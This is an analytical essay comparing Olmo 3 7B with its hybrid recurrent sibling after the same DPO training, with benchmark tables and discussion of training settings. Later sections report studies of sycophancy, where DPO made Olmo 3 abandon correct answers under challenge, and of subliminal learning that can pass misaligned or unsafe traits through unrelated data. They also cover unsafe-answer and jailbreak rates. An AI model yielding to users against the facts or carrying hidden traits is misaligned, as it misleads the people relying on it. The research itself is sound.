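Both models have 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. In Olmo 3, eight layers attend to the whole text, and the other 24 use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those 24 layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the other eight. Gated DeltaNet layers use somewhat more parameters, so they cut the number of heads (parallel units within each layer) from 32 to 30, which kept size and training speed about equal.

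A quarter of the layers in each sibling can therefore look up exact text anywhere in a prompt. The comparison is between recurrence and short-range attention, so it cannot show how a model with no attention, such as Mamba, would respond to the same data.

The siblings also differ in ways unrelated to their layers. The table combines figures from Merrill and colleagues, Ettinger and colleagues, and the base model's card, Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*.

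| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens, 7B data mix | 5.50 trillion tokens, improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Mid-training | One run of 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, merged; larger batches, lightly filtered data |
| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens, YaRN | 100 billion tokens, DroPE |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 45.4 billion tokens, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.6 billion tokens with added tool-use data, learning rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
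| Dolci Instruct SFT | Learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Same data, learning rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶, β = 5 | Same data and settings |

Such details can matter as much as the layers. YaRN and DroPE both prepare a model for longer texts. YaRN rescales the signal that tells attention layers where each token stands, and DroPE removes it. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, the base version of Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at about 64,000 tokens, and the base version of the hybrid, which used DroPE, scored 85.0. When Merrill and colleagues trained a version of the hybrid with YaRN instead, it scored 76.9, so more than half of the 14-point lead came from the choice of DroPE.

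Both instruct models went through the last three stages in the order shown. Training on reasoning traces first raised the benchmark average of an early Olmo 3 Instruct by 3.3 points, even though that model answers directly. The added tool-use data made this stage about 5% longer for the hybrid. Olmo 3 then went through reinforcement learning. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid Instruct DPO* lists no such stage for the hybrid, so the two models can only be compared up to DPO.

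### What the same preference pairs added

Merrill and colleagues compared the siblings on 15 benchmarks. MMLU, PopQA and GPQA test knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and ZebraLogic test reasoning. MATH, OMEGA and the two AIME contests test mathematics, and HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench test programming. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges which of two answers is better, and the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

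The gains in the last two columns are each model's DPO score minus its own SFT score.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 SFT | Hybrid SFT | Olmo 3 DPO | Hybrid DPO | Gain, Olmo 3 | Gain, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 16.8 | 20.7 | 21.0 | +4.2 | +4.2 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| BBH | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 | +18.3 | +10.0 |
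| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 17.0 | 28.4 | 29.1 | +10.4 | +12.1 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 72.9 | +14.5 | +6.2 |
| OMEGA | 14.4 | 16.0 | 22.8 | 19.5 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 | +16.8 | +3.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 | +13.2 | +1.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 69.8 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 75.1 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| MBPP+ | 56.5 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.9 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 22.0 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
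| IFEval | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 | +21.5 | +30.7 |

After instruction tuning, the sibling models scored within two points of each other on 11 of the 15 benchmarks, and the hybrid led by 1.1 points on average. After DPO, they were within two points on only five, and the transformer led by 1.2 points on average. The two diverged more than these averages suggest. With the same preference pairs, the transformer gained 16.8 points on AIME 2024 and the hybrid gained 3.4, while on AlpacaEval the transformer gained 21.5 and the hybrid 30.7.

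Gains are a better measure than final scores because they leave out what each model learned in pretraining. For example, the hybrid led on MMLU by 4.8 points before DPO and 4.5 after it, so the preference pairs contributed almost nothing to its lead.

The results show that the datasets are usable for this hybrid. It trained on the unchanged files with the same loss functions, and DPO raised its score on 14 of the 15 benchmarks. How closely the siblings match depends on the behavior. They follow exact instructions about equally well on IFEval, but they differ by 13 points in how often a judge prefers their answers. Most of the other benchmarks measure ability more than alignment, but their results are still evidence against the premise that behavior depends mostly on the data, because the same preference pairs had very different effects on two closely related models.

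That does not make architecture the cause. The siblings also differ in their earlier training, and the hybrid ran on less mature software.

### Rounding errors in the recurrent state

A recurrent layer rewrites its state at every token, and the software rounds the new state before storing it. An attention layer rounds each key and value once, when it stores them, and leaves them alone afterward. Let $R_t$ be the new rounding error at token $t$. The total error $E_t$ in a Gated DeltaNet state then follows nearly the same rule as the state itself:

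$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + R_t$$

The key $k_t$ has length 1 and $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the bracketed term cannot enlarge an old error, and the gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks it. Halloran and colleagues proved a similar result for Mamba. But every token adds a new error. If the gate stays at 0.999 and each rounding error is at most $r$, the total can reach $r/(1-0.999)$, or 1,000 times $r$, in the worst case.

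Rounding can also keep an entry in the model's state from decaying. In the 16-bit BF16 format, the next number below 1 is about 0.996. Suppose a state entry of 1 should shrink by 0.1% per token. The result, 0.999, is closer to 1 than to 0.996, so the software rounds it back to 1 at every token. After 1,000 tokens the entry is still 1, although exact arithmetic would have reduced it to about 0.37. The 32-bit FP32 format has much finer steps and avoids this.

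Merrill and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind when they tested the finished hybrid with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless they turned off two optimizations. One reuses computation when several prompts begin with the same text. The other, compilation, combines many small operations into faster ones and slightly changes how the results round. When they turned compilation back on but stored the state in FP32, the scores were about as good as without compilation, which suggests that repeated rounding of the state was part of the cause.

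Safe settings slowed generation. At a context of 4,000 tokens, the hybrid generated about 3,000 tokens per second with compilation and about 1,500 without it, compared with 2,164 for Olmo 3. Later changes to vLLM recovered much of the lost speed.

Rounding is a poor explanation for the gap after DPO, though. The published scores come from runs with the safe settings, and Nathan Lambert, who led the hybrid's post-training, writes in Interconnects that the team also kept the state in FP32 for the final evaluations. Errors that build up token by token should also do the most damage in long outputs, but the gap is smaller for the version of the hybrid that writes by far the longest ones. That version, trained only on reasoning traces, scored 66.2 on AIME 2024, 3.4 points below its sibling, while the DPO version, which answers directly, trails by 13.4 points.

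Other decoding settings were nearly the same. Both evaluations sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. But Merrill and colleagues' scores for Olmo 3 match those of Ettinger and colleagues to the decimal, so Merrill's team apparently reused the older measurements and ran only the hybrid on the newer software. Running both models on the same software version would remove the doubt this creates about the comparison.

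### Training settings and response length

Ettinger and colleagues tuned preference training on their own transformers. They varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, and picked the final prompt mixture after testing nine candidates. Merrill and colleagues then used the resulting data, learning rate and $\beta$ to train the hybrid. Both siblings therefore trained on identical data, but that data had already been tuned for the transformer.

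Both Olmo runs use length-normalized DPO, which in effect divides $\beta$ by the number of tokens in each response, so their $\beta = 5$ is not directly comparable to the 0.1 of the earlier Mamba and Zephyr runs. The effective multiplier is 5/50, or 0.1, for a 50-token response, the same as in the earlier runs, and 0.01 for a 500-token response.

For instruction tuning (SFT), by contrast, the hybrid had its own learning rate, less than a third of the transformer's. The objection that the hybrid was trained with a transformer's settings therefore applies to DPO, where the sibling models' results diverged, but not to SFT.

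An experiment on Olmo 3 suggests what a badly fitted learning rate might look like. Ettinger and colleagues trained the transformer on increasing numbers of pairs that contrast a large Qwen3 model with a tiny one. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or declined, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. The hybrid's results resemble an early point on these curves. It gained more than the transformer on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, but only a fifth as much on AIME 2024. This pattern would occur if the same learning rate had changed the hybrid's behavior less.

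That is a conjecture, but a few more DPO runs of the hybrid at higher learning rates would test it. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used a suitable design on Dolci Instruct pairs, searching over learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each model.

Response length could produce a similar pattern. Models tend to do better on MATH and AIME when they write out more of their working. Preference pairs encourage this because the chosen response is usually longer. In a fifth of the large-versus-tiny pairs, it was longer by 564 tokens or more. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs, which shortened the model's answers and lowered its scores on both mathematics benchmarks. They kept the limit because they preferred the shorter answers. The remaining pairs could still teach a model to write more, and the transformer may have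 learned this more strongly than the hybrid.

Both siblings can solve difficult reasoning problems. After SFT on reasoning traces, the transformer scored 69.6 on AIME 2024 and 84.1 on BBH, and the hybrid scored 66.2 and 84.6. After the next stage, which teaches direct answers, both models' AIME 2024 scores fell to 6.7. The scores after DPO therefore depend heavily on how much of its existing skill each model uses when it answers without a separate reasoning trace.

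ZebraLogic fits this account less well, since step-by-step work also helps with its puzzles, yet the hybrid gained slightly more on them. Merrill and colleagues give no response lengths in their post-training comparison. Counting the tokens in the two public DPO models' answers would show whether the transformer writes longer ones.

### A different kind of student

Lambert's best guess is that the hybrid is "a sufficiently different student model". Most of the Dolci responses come from stronger teacher models, and the teacher that suits one base model may not suit another. Merrill and colleagues suggest the same and expect that data adapted to the hybrid would raise its scores.

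After Dolci Instruct SFT, the hybrid was slightly ahead of its sibling on average. A mismatch between the hybrid and the teachers should do the most damage at that stage, because the model imitates the teachers' text word for word. Any mismatch would therefore have to be specific to the preference pairs. That is possible, because a contrast between two responses may be less informative for one model than for another.

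Neither sibling had the advantage of on-policy pairs, which include the model's own responses. The models that generated the responses in Dolci's pairs include Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 and the older OLMo 2, but not Olmo 3.

Ai2's comparison of how well hybrids and transformers predict individual tokens also makes the "different student" idea more specific. The hybrid's lead almost disappears when the next token repeats an earlier passage word for word, and the lead shrinks as the repeated passage gets longer. Each line of worked mathematics copies most of the expression above it, so the hybrid should have little advantage there. That alone would not put the hybrid behind, however. Its base model scored slightly higher than Olmo 3's on mathematics (55.1 against 54.6), and it fell behind only in post-training.

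Even if the hybrid learns differently from the same post-training data, its layers may not be the cause. It was pretrained on a different data mixture from the transformer, and its long-context training was twice as long and used a different method. Merrill and colleagues mention the long-context recipe as a possible cause. A second transformer, pretrained exactly as the hybrid was, would separate the effect of the layers from these other differences, but training one at this size would be expensive.

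### One training run of each model

Merrill and colleagues report a single DPO run of the hybrid. Ettinger and colleagues averaged Olmo 3's scores over three evaluations, which reduces the noise from random sampling of answers but not the noise from training, since all three evaluations test the same weights.

The gap in mathematics is unlikely to be due to luck with particular questions. The 13.4-point difference on AIME 2024 amounts to only about four of its 30 questions, but the transformer is also ahead on MATH, OMEGA and AIME 2025, and the evaluations used 32 sampled answers to each AIME question. A different order of training examples could still shift all four scores together. The small spread between the 8-billion-parameter SFT runs in *Tülu 3* does not rule this out, because single benchmarks can vary more than an average and that experiment did not repeat DPO.

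BBH in particular is a sensitive instrument. Ettinger and colleagues trained one early Olmo 3 checkpoint on several sets of preference pairs and otherwise aimed for comparable runs:

| Preference pairs | BBH | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 47.7 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| Large versus tiny Qwen3 only | 49.5 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-judged only, final version | 53.6 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
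| Both combined | 66.9 | 80.0 | 49.8 |
| *Olmo Hybrid, both combined* | *57.3* | *72.9* | *56.3* |

Changing only the source of the pairs moved one transformer's BBH score by more than 17 points, compared with the 12-point gap between the siblings. A gap as large as the siblings' can therefore occur without a change of architecture.

The hybrid's results also resemble those of the transformer trained only on GPT-judged pairs, with a high AlpacaEval score but a smaller gain in mathematics. Perhaps the hybrid learned less from the contrast between the large and the tiny model. Training it on each kind of pair separately would test this, and repeating each run with another seed would show how much of the pattern is noise.

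### No safety test of the hybrid

Both siblings also trained on Dolci's safety data. The SFT mixture has about 110,000 safety prompts and the DPO mixture about 26,700, roughly a tenth of its pairs. It is unknown whether the hybrid learned the same caution as the transformer. Merrill and colleagues did not examine safety and leave it to future work, and nobody seems to have published a safety test of the hybrid's checkpoints since.

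The safety row in the hybrid's model card lists scores for Olmo 3 and other transformers, not for the hybrid. The row has nine values for eleven models, and the same nine values appear in Ai2's card for Olmo 3. The first two, 89.2 and 90.2, can be mistaken for the hybrid's scores because they are under the columns for its SFT and DPO versions.

Olmo 3's preference training did affect safety, so its results are not a reliable substitute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on two collections of harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the Instruct SFT model 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate, and the final model's rate, after reinforcement learning, was 3.9%. On AILuminate, the rates for the base, SFT and final models were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Ettinger and colleagues' own safety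 average changed less, from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 for the final model.

The direction of the effect on the transformer thus depends on the test. The same preference pairs affected the hybrid differently from the transformer in mathematics and chat, so they may well have affected it differently here too. The hybrid's SFT and DPO checkpoints are both public, and running the two collections on them would take little work.

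Such a test would need a baseline for ordinary variation between models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) found that transformers with the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds fail on noticeably different prompts. If the Olmo siblings also failed on different prompts, that alone would not show that the recurrent layers were the cause.

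### Granite 4.0 Micro and H-Micro

IBM has published safety scores for two sibling models with 3 billion parameters each, Granite 4.0 Micro and H-Micro. Micro is a transformer with 40 attention layers, while H-Micro has four attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. H-Micro depends far more on recurrence than Olmo Hybrid does, since only one in ten of its layers uses attention, compared with one in four in Olmo Hybrid.

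Less is known about how IBM trained Micro and H-Micro. IBM made H-Micro from its base model with SFT, reinforcement learning and model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models. The SFT data for the Granite 4.0 models came mainly from public datasets with permissive licenses, IBM's own synthetic data and a small human-curated set. IBM does not name the public datasets in H-Micro's model card, and the rest of the data is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the training. IBM also does not state there that Micro and H-Micro had the same examples, settings and merging steps, so they are siblings in a looser sense than the Olmo pair.

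These results partly repeat the Olmo pattern. On Arena-Hard, another test in which a model judges answers, H-Micro scored 36.2 and Micro 25.8. H-Micro also led by two points on both AlpacaEval and IFEval, but trailed by three on BBH. In mathematics, H-Micro trailed by four points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and led by four on the harder Minerva Math. This split is hard to reconcile with a general weakness of hybrids in mathematics after post-training.

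The safety benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and AttaQ, consist of harmful or provocative questions, and a higher score means a safer model. IBM also lists two larger hybrids, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Attention layers | Mamba-2 layers | Parameters (active) | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 40 | 0 | 3B (3B) | 97.06 | 86.05 |
| H-Micro | 4 | 36 | 3B (3B) | 96.28 | 84.44 |
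| H-Tiny | 4 | 36 | 7B (1B) | 97.77 | 86.61 |
| H-Small | 4 | 36 | 32B (9B) | 97.30 | 86.64 |

The hybrid H-Micro scores slightly below its transformer sibling on both tests, but the other two hybrids score slightly above the transformer. Recurrent layers evidently do not prevent a model from learning to handle plainly harmful questions. This is good evidence that the data is usable for safety training in hybrids. It also suggests that the two siblings behave similarly on easy prompts, though their training may have differed.

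The gap between Micro and H-Micro is hard to interpret because IBM does not give the number of prompts. If the SALAD-Bench score is the share of safe answers, Micro gives unsafe answers to about 29 prompts in 1,000 and H-Micro to 37, or about a quarter more. With 1,000 prompts, this difference would be about one standard error and could easily be chance, but with 20,000 it would be more than four standard errors.

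Scores this close to the maximum can hide larger differences between models. Suppose one model refuses 97% of plain harmful requests and 90% of the same requests disguised as fiction, while another refuses 96% and 60%. A benchmark made up mostly of plain requests would rate the two as nearly equal. The Granite scores therefore cannot establish that the models are equally robust.

They also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so a fair comparison also needs harmless ones that look dangerous, like those in the Tülu 3 safety data. Five days after the release, IBM added a default system prompt to H-Micro's chat template that asks for professional, accurate and safe responses, but it didn't state whether the published scores were obtained with that prompt.

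## How a dataset's effect depends on the model that learns from it

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid gained different amounts from the same preference pairs. A dataset's effect also varies a good deal between two transformers, so one needs to account for that variation before attributing the difference to recurrence.

### Five preference datasets on eight transformers

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on eight instruction-tuned transformers with five public datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. The datasets were the Tülu 3 preference data, UltraFeedback, ORPO (a general mixture), HelpSteer (focused on helpfulness) and Code-Preference-Pairs (only programming tasks). The table gives the change in each model's average over 14 benchmarks.

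| Model | Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer | Code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.87 | +1.30 | +2.00 | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.01 | +1.84 | +1.97 | +0.47 | +1.56 |
| Apertus 8B | +2.76 | +1.55 | +1.76 | +0.48 | +0.16 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +3.23 | +2.22 | +2.04 | +0.74 | +1.47 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +4.26 | +2.94 | −0.92 | −0.10 | −0.69 |
| Instella 3B | +2.06 | +1.35 | +0.16 | +0.41 | +0.19 |
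| SmolLM2 1.7B | +1.27 | +1.09 | +0.01 | −0.38 | −1.41 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.34 | +3.27 | +2.39 | +1.70 | +2.01 |

The Tülu data produced the largest gain in every model, but that gain ranged from 1.3 to 4.3 points. ORPO, HelpSteer and the code pairs each lowered the average of at least one model. In an analysis of variance on the forty gains, the dataset accounts for about 53% of the variation, the model for 28%, and particular combinations of dataset and model, along with noise, for the rest. This partly supports the premise that data matters more than the model, but only among transformers.

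A dataset's effect differs between models far more on single benchmarks than on average scores. Djuhera and colleagues instruction-tuned the Llama and Qwen models on the same Tülu 3 data. Training on UltraFeedback then raised Qwen's IFEval score by 7.7 points and lowered Llama's by 0.9. Training on the code pairs lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 9.9 points and raised Qwen's by 0.3.

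The gains of the two Olmo siblings differ by 8.3 points on both BBH and MATH and by 9.2 on AlpacaEval, and some of the gaps between Llama and Qwen are at least as large. Only the siblings' AIME gaps, 13.4 and 11.8 points, are larger than all of the gaps between Llama and Qwen. Averaged over all 15 benchmarks, the hybrid gained 71% as much as its sibling. In the table, Apertus also gained 71% as much as Llama from the Tülu data, and neither of those models has recurrent layers.

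The baseline probably overstates the ordinary variation between siblings, because Llama and Qwen were pretrained on different corpora, while the Olmo siblings were pretrained on similar ones. The fixed settings may also have suited some of the eight models better than others. Even so, the baseline shows that a single transformer–hybrid comparison is weak evidence about architecture. The gains from the Tülu data have a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the eight models, so the difference between two randomly chosen transformers has a standard deviation of about 1.5. Architecture would have to change the average by about 3 points, as much as the whole gain from DPO in this study, for a single pair to distinguish its effect from ordinary variation. With nine such pairs, the standard error would fall to 0.5.

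### Self-written and borrowed responses

One reason for the variation may be that the responses in public preference datasets are off-policy, meaning they came from models other than the one being trained. The alternative is to sample new responses to the same prompts from the model being trained and have a judge rank them.

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared self-written and borrowed responses to UltraFeedback's prompts, using two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They used DPO and the same reward model for ranking throughout, and changed only the source of the responses. For Meta's version, self-written responses gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval's mathematics prompts (by 5.7 points) and coding prompts (by 7.0 points). Borrowed responses did better on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). Answer length did not explain the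 pattern.

An equal mixture of borrowed and self-written responses worked best, with the total number of pairs unchanged, but how much it helped depended on the model. The Tülu 3 SFT model scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval with the mixture, 14.2 with borrowed responses alone and 15.2 with self-written ones alone. Meta's version scored 29.4, 27.9 and 27.3, so mixing beat the better single source by only 1.5 points, compared with more than 5 for the Tülu model.

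Responses that improve the model that wrote them can fail to improve another model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B on their own responses, and they improved in 10 and 11 of 14 settings, respectively. When EuroLLM was trained on aya's responses instead, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing.

After DPO, Olmo Hybrid is weaker than its sibling in mathematics but stronger on AlpacaEval. This resembles the difference between training on borrowed responses and training on self-written ones. Neither sibling wrote its own preference pairs, so this difference can explain the gap only if the borrowed responses suited the hybrid less. One could test this directly by sampling responses to the Dolci prompts from each sibling, ranking them with the same judge and repeating DPO on each model's own responses. If the gap in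 mathematics closed, the cause would be how well the responses fit the hybrid rather than an inability to learn from preferences.

### Why the best-scoring model may not be the best teacher

The choice of teacher raises a similar problem for instruction tuning. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to build open reasoning data, generated 31,600 training examples with each of several teachers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. DeepSeek-R1 was a stronger model than QwQ-32B, scoring 9 points higher on the coding benchmark CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, an engineering entrance exam. But QwQ-32B was the better teacher. Its student averaged 44.2 across eight benchmarks when trained on coding questions, compared with 42.3 for R1's student, and 44.2 compared with 41.6 when trained on mathematics questions.

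That experiment had only one student, so it doesn't show whether QwQ-32B is a good teacher for other models too. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five base models on solutions from each of 11 teachers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second as a teacher for Llama 3.1 8B but seventh for Qwen 2.5 7B. The teacher that itself scored highest, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was not the best teacher for any of the five.

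*When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026), a study of 30 teachers and six students, found that the strongest teacher may provide worse training data even when every answer is correct. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi K3, itself a hybrid, scored highest among the teachers, at 27.0, but its student scored lowest, at 19.7. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, at 22.8. K3's student seems to have learned to reason at the same length as K3, but not as accurately.

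Yang, Lai and their co-authors propose that good training text is unfamiliar to the student but not alien to it. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_t \text{rank}(y_t)}{\sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token's rank is 1 if the student gives it the highest probability at that position, 2 if it gives it the second highest, and so on. The denominator is the student's total surprise. For a single token with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1/0.105, or about 9.5, and the student has little to learn from it. A token with probability 0.1 that ranks second has a ratio of 0.87, and one with probability 0.01 that ranks twelfth has a ratio of 2.6. Lower ratios were associated with higher scores after training, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 across the five students.

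All five models were transformers, but the ratio requires only next-token probabilities, so it also works for Mamba and hybrid models. Calculating it for the Dolci responses under both Olmo models would take little compute and would help check Lambert's guess that the hybrid is a different kind of student.

### How preference pairs made Olmo 3 agree with mistakes

DPO can also change behavior that does not appear in the preference pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. They then challenged each correct answer with one of 11 short replies, such as "Are you sure?" or a demand to acknowledge the mistake. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

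To find the source, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint separately on the two main parts of Dolci's preference data. The GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the increase. In the other part, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs produced a rate of 35%, higher than the full dataset did. When they swapped the labels on these pairs, so that the 0.6B model's responses counted as chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%.

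Yet the pairs contain almost nothing that looks like giving in to a user. Only 4% of Dolci's preference examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. Chosen responses agree with the user no more often than rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorses a false premise, that response is the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

The explanation lies in the labels, which also identify the author. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the best way to predict the label is to ask which response $C$ is more likely to have written. The ideal score for a response is therefore $\log\,(p_C(y \mid x)/p_R(y \mid x))$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two models give it. DPO's own score is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Setting the two equal, up to a constant for each prompt, gives

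$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In this idealized case, DPO makes the student more likely to do whatever $C$ does more than $R$, good or bad. Qwen3 32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A student that generalizes from the difference between them can become more likely to give in without seeing an example of giving in.

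If this account is right, the student's rate should rise with the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from different combinations of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models, and the log-ratio explained 76% of the variation. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which fits the idea that most of the increase comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Capability could still explain part of the increase, since larger models in these families tend to give in more often.

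Filtering the dataset did not fix the problem either. The researchers scored each pair by how closely the difference between the model's internal representations of its two responses resembled the change that DPO had caused on the test questions. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not lower the rate. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so reading the examples would not reveal it.

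A fixed pair of authors has another side effect. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well an irrelevant habit predicts the label. If the habit appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, the accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the large model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the small one in 20%, a guess based only on headings will pick the chosen response 80% of the time. A student model can therefore lower its DPO loss by learning to write headings. When the responses come from varied sources, such differences in style partly cancel out.

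In these experiments, the original preference pairs, written by many models and ranked by a judge, raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Versions with responses from just one large model and one small model lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Pairs of this second kind had greatly improved Olmo 3 7B's performance in mathematics, though with different prompts and settings.

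### How far the agreement result extends

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reach a different conclusion about the source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. They tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three other benchmarks at each stage of training. Olmo 3's sycophancy scores were already between 60% and 84% after SFT, and DPO raised them by only 2.2 to 4.0 points.

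The benchmark closest to Blank and colleagues' test also challenges correct answers, but with four escalating rebuttals, some with justifications and citations. Olmo 3 already gave in to these 60.5% of the time after SFT. DPO can therefore double the rate at which a model yields to a bare "Are you sure?" without being the main source of sycophancy. Both studies found that Tülu 3 8B's own DPO data slightly lowered its rate. But when Blank and colleagues trained its SFT checkpoint on Dolci's preference data, or on the Tülu prompts with new responses from the two Qwen3 models, the rate more than doubled.

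Average rates also don't show which questions cause a model to yield. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. They wrote the assistant's verdict on a moral question for it, had the user push back, and recorded how each checkpoint responded to each question. They then used other checkpoints' responses to predict a released model's pattern across questions, beyond what those checkpoints' behavior without pressure could predict. For Tülu 3 8B, using its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model with the same Llama base but different post-training removed only 19%.

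The pattern of weak spots therefore depends heavily on post-training. However, Huang and Cai varied the post-training on a fixed base model, whereas reusing Dolci on a hybrid changes the base model and keeps the post-training data. A test of whether a hybrid matches a transformer's robustness should still compare the two question by question, as well as by their average rates.

### Hidden traits in unrelated text

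In the Dolci pairs, the two authors' responses at least differ in meaning and quality. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass through data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
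2. The teacher writes text unrelated to owls, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining text.
5. They train a control student in the same way on text written without the system prompt.

When asked for its favorite animal, the student tends to name the teacher's favorite more often than the control does. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the same protocol also passes on misaligned and unsafe behavior.

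Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Their theory explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The matrix $J$ describes how each output changes with each weight, so the teacher's outputs shift by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that moves the student's outputs toward the teacher's changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. The overlap of that change with the teacher's is

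$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher never moves away from the teacher during training and usually moves toward it, even if the training text consists only of numbers. This is not guaranteed for a student that starts from different weights, such as a Mamba model trained from scratch, which has a different set of weights from a transformer.

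Experiments show that a student model picks up a teacher's preference much more strongly when both start from the same model, though a shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned two models on the same million number sequences, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written while prompted to love cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama 3.1 8B student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

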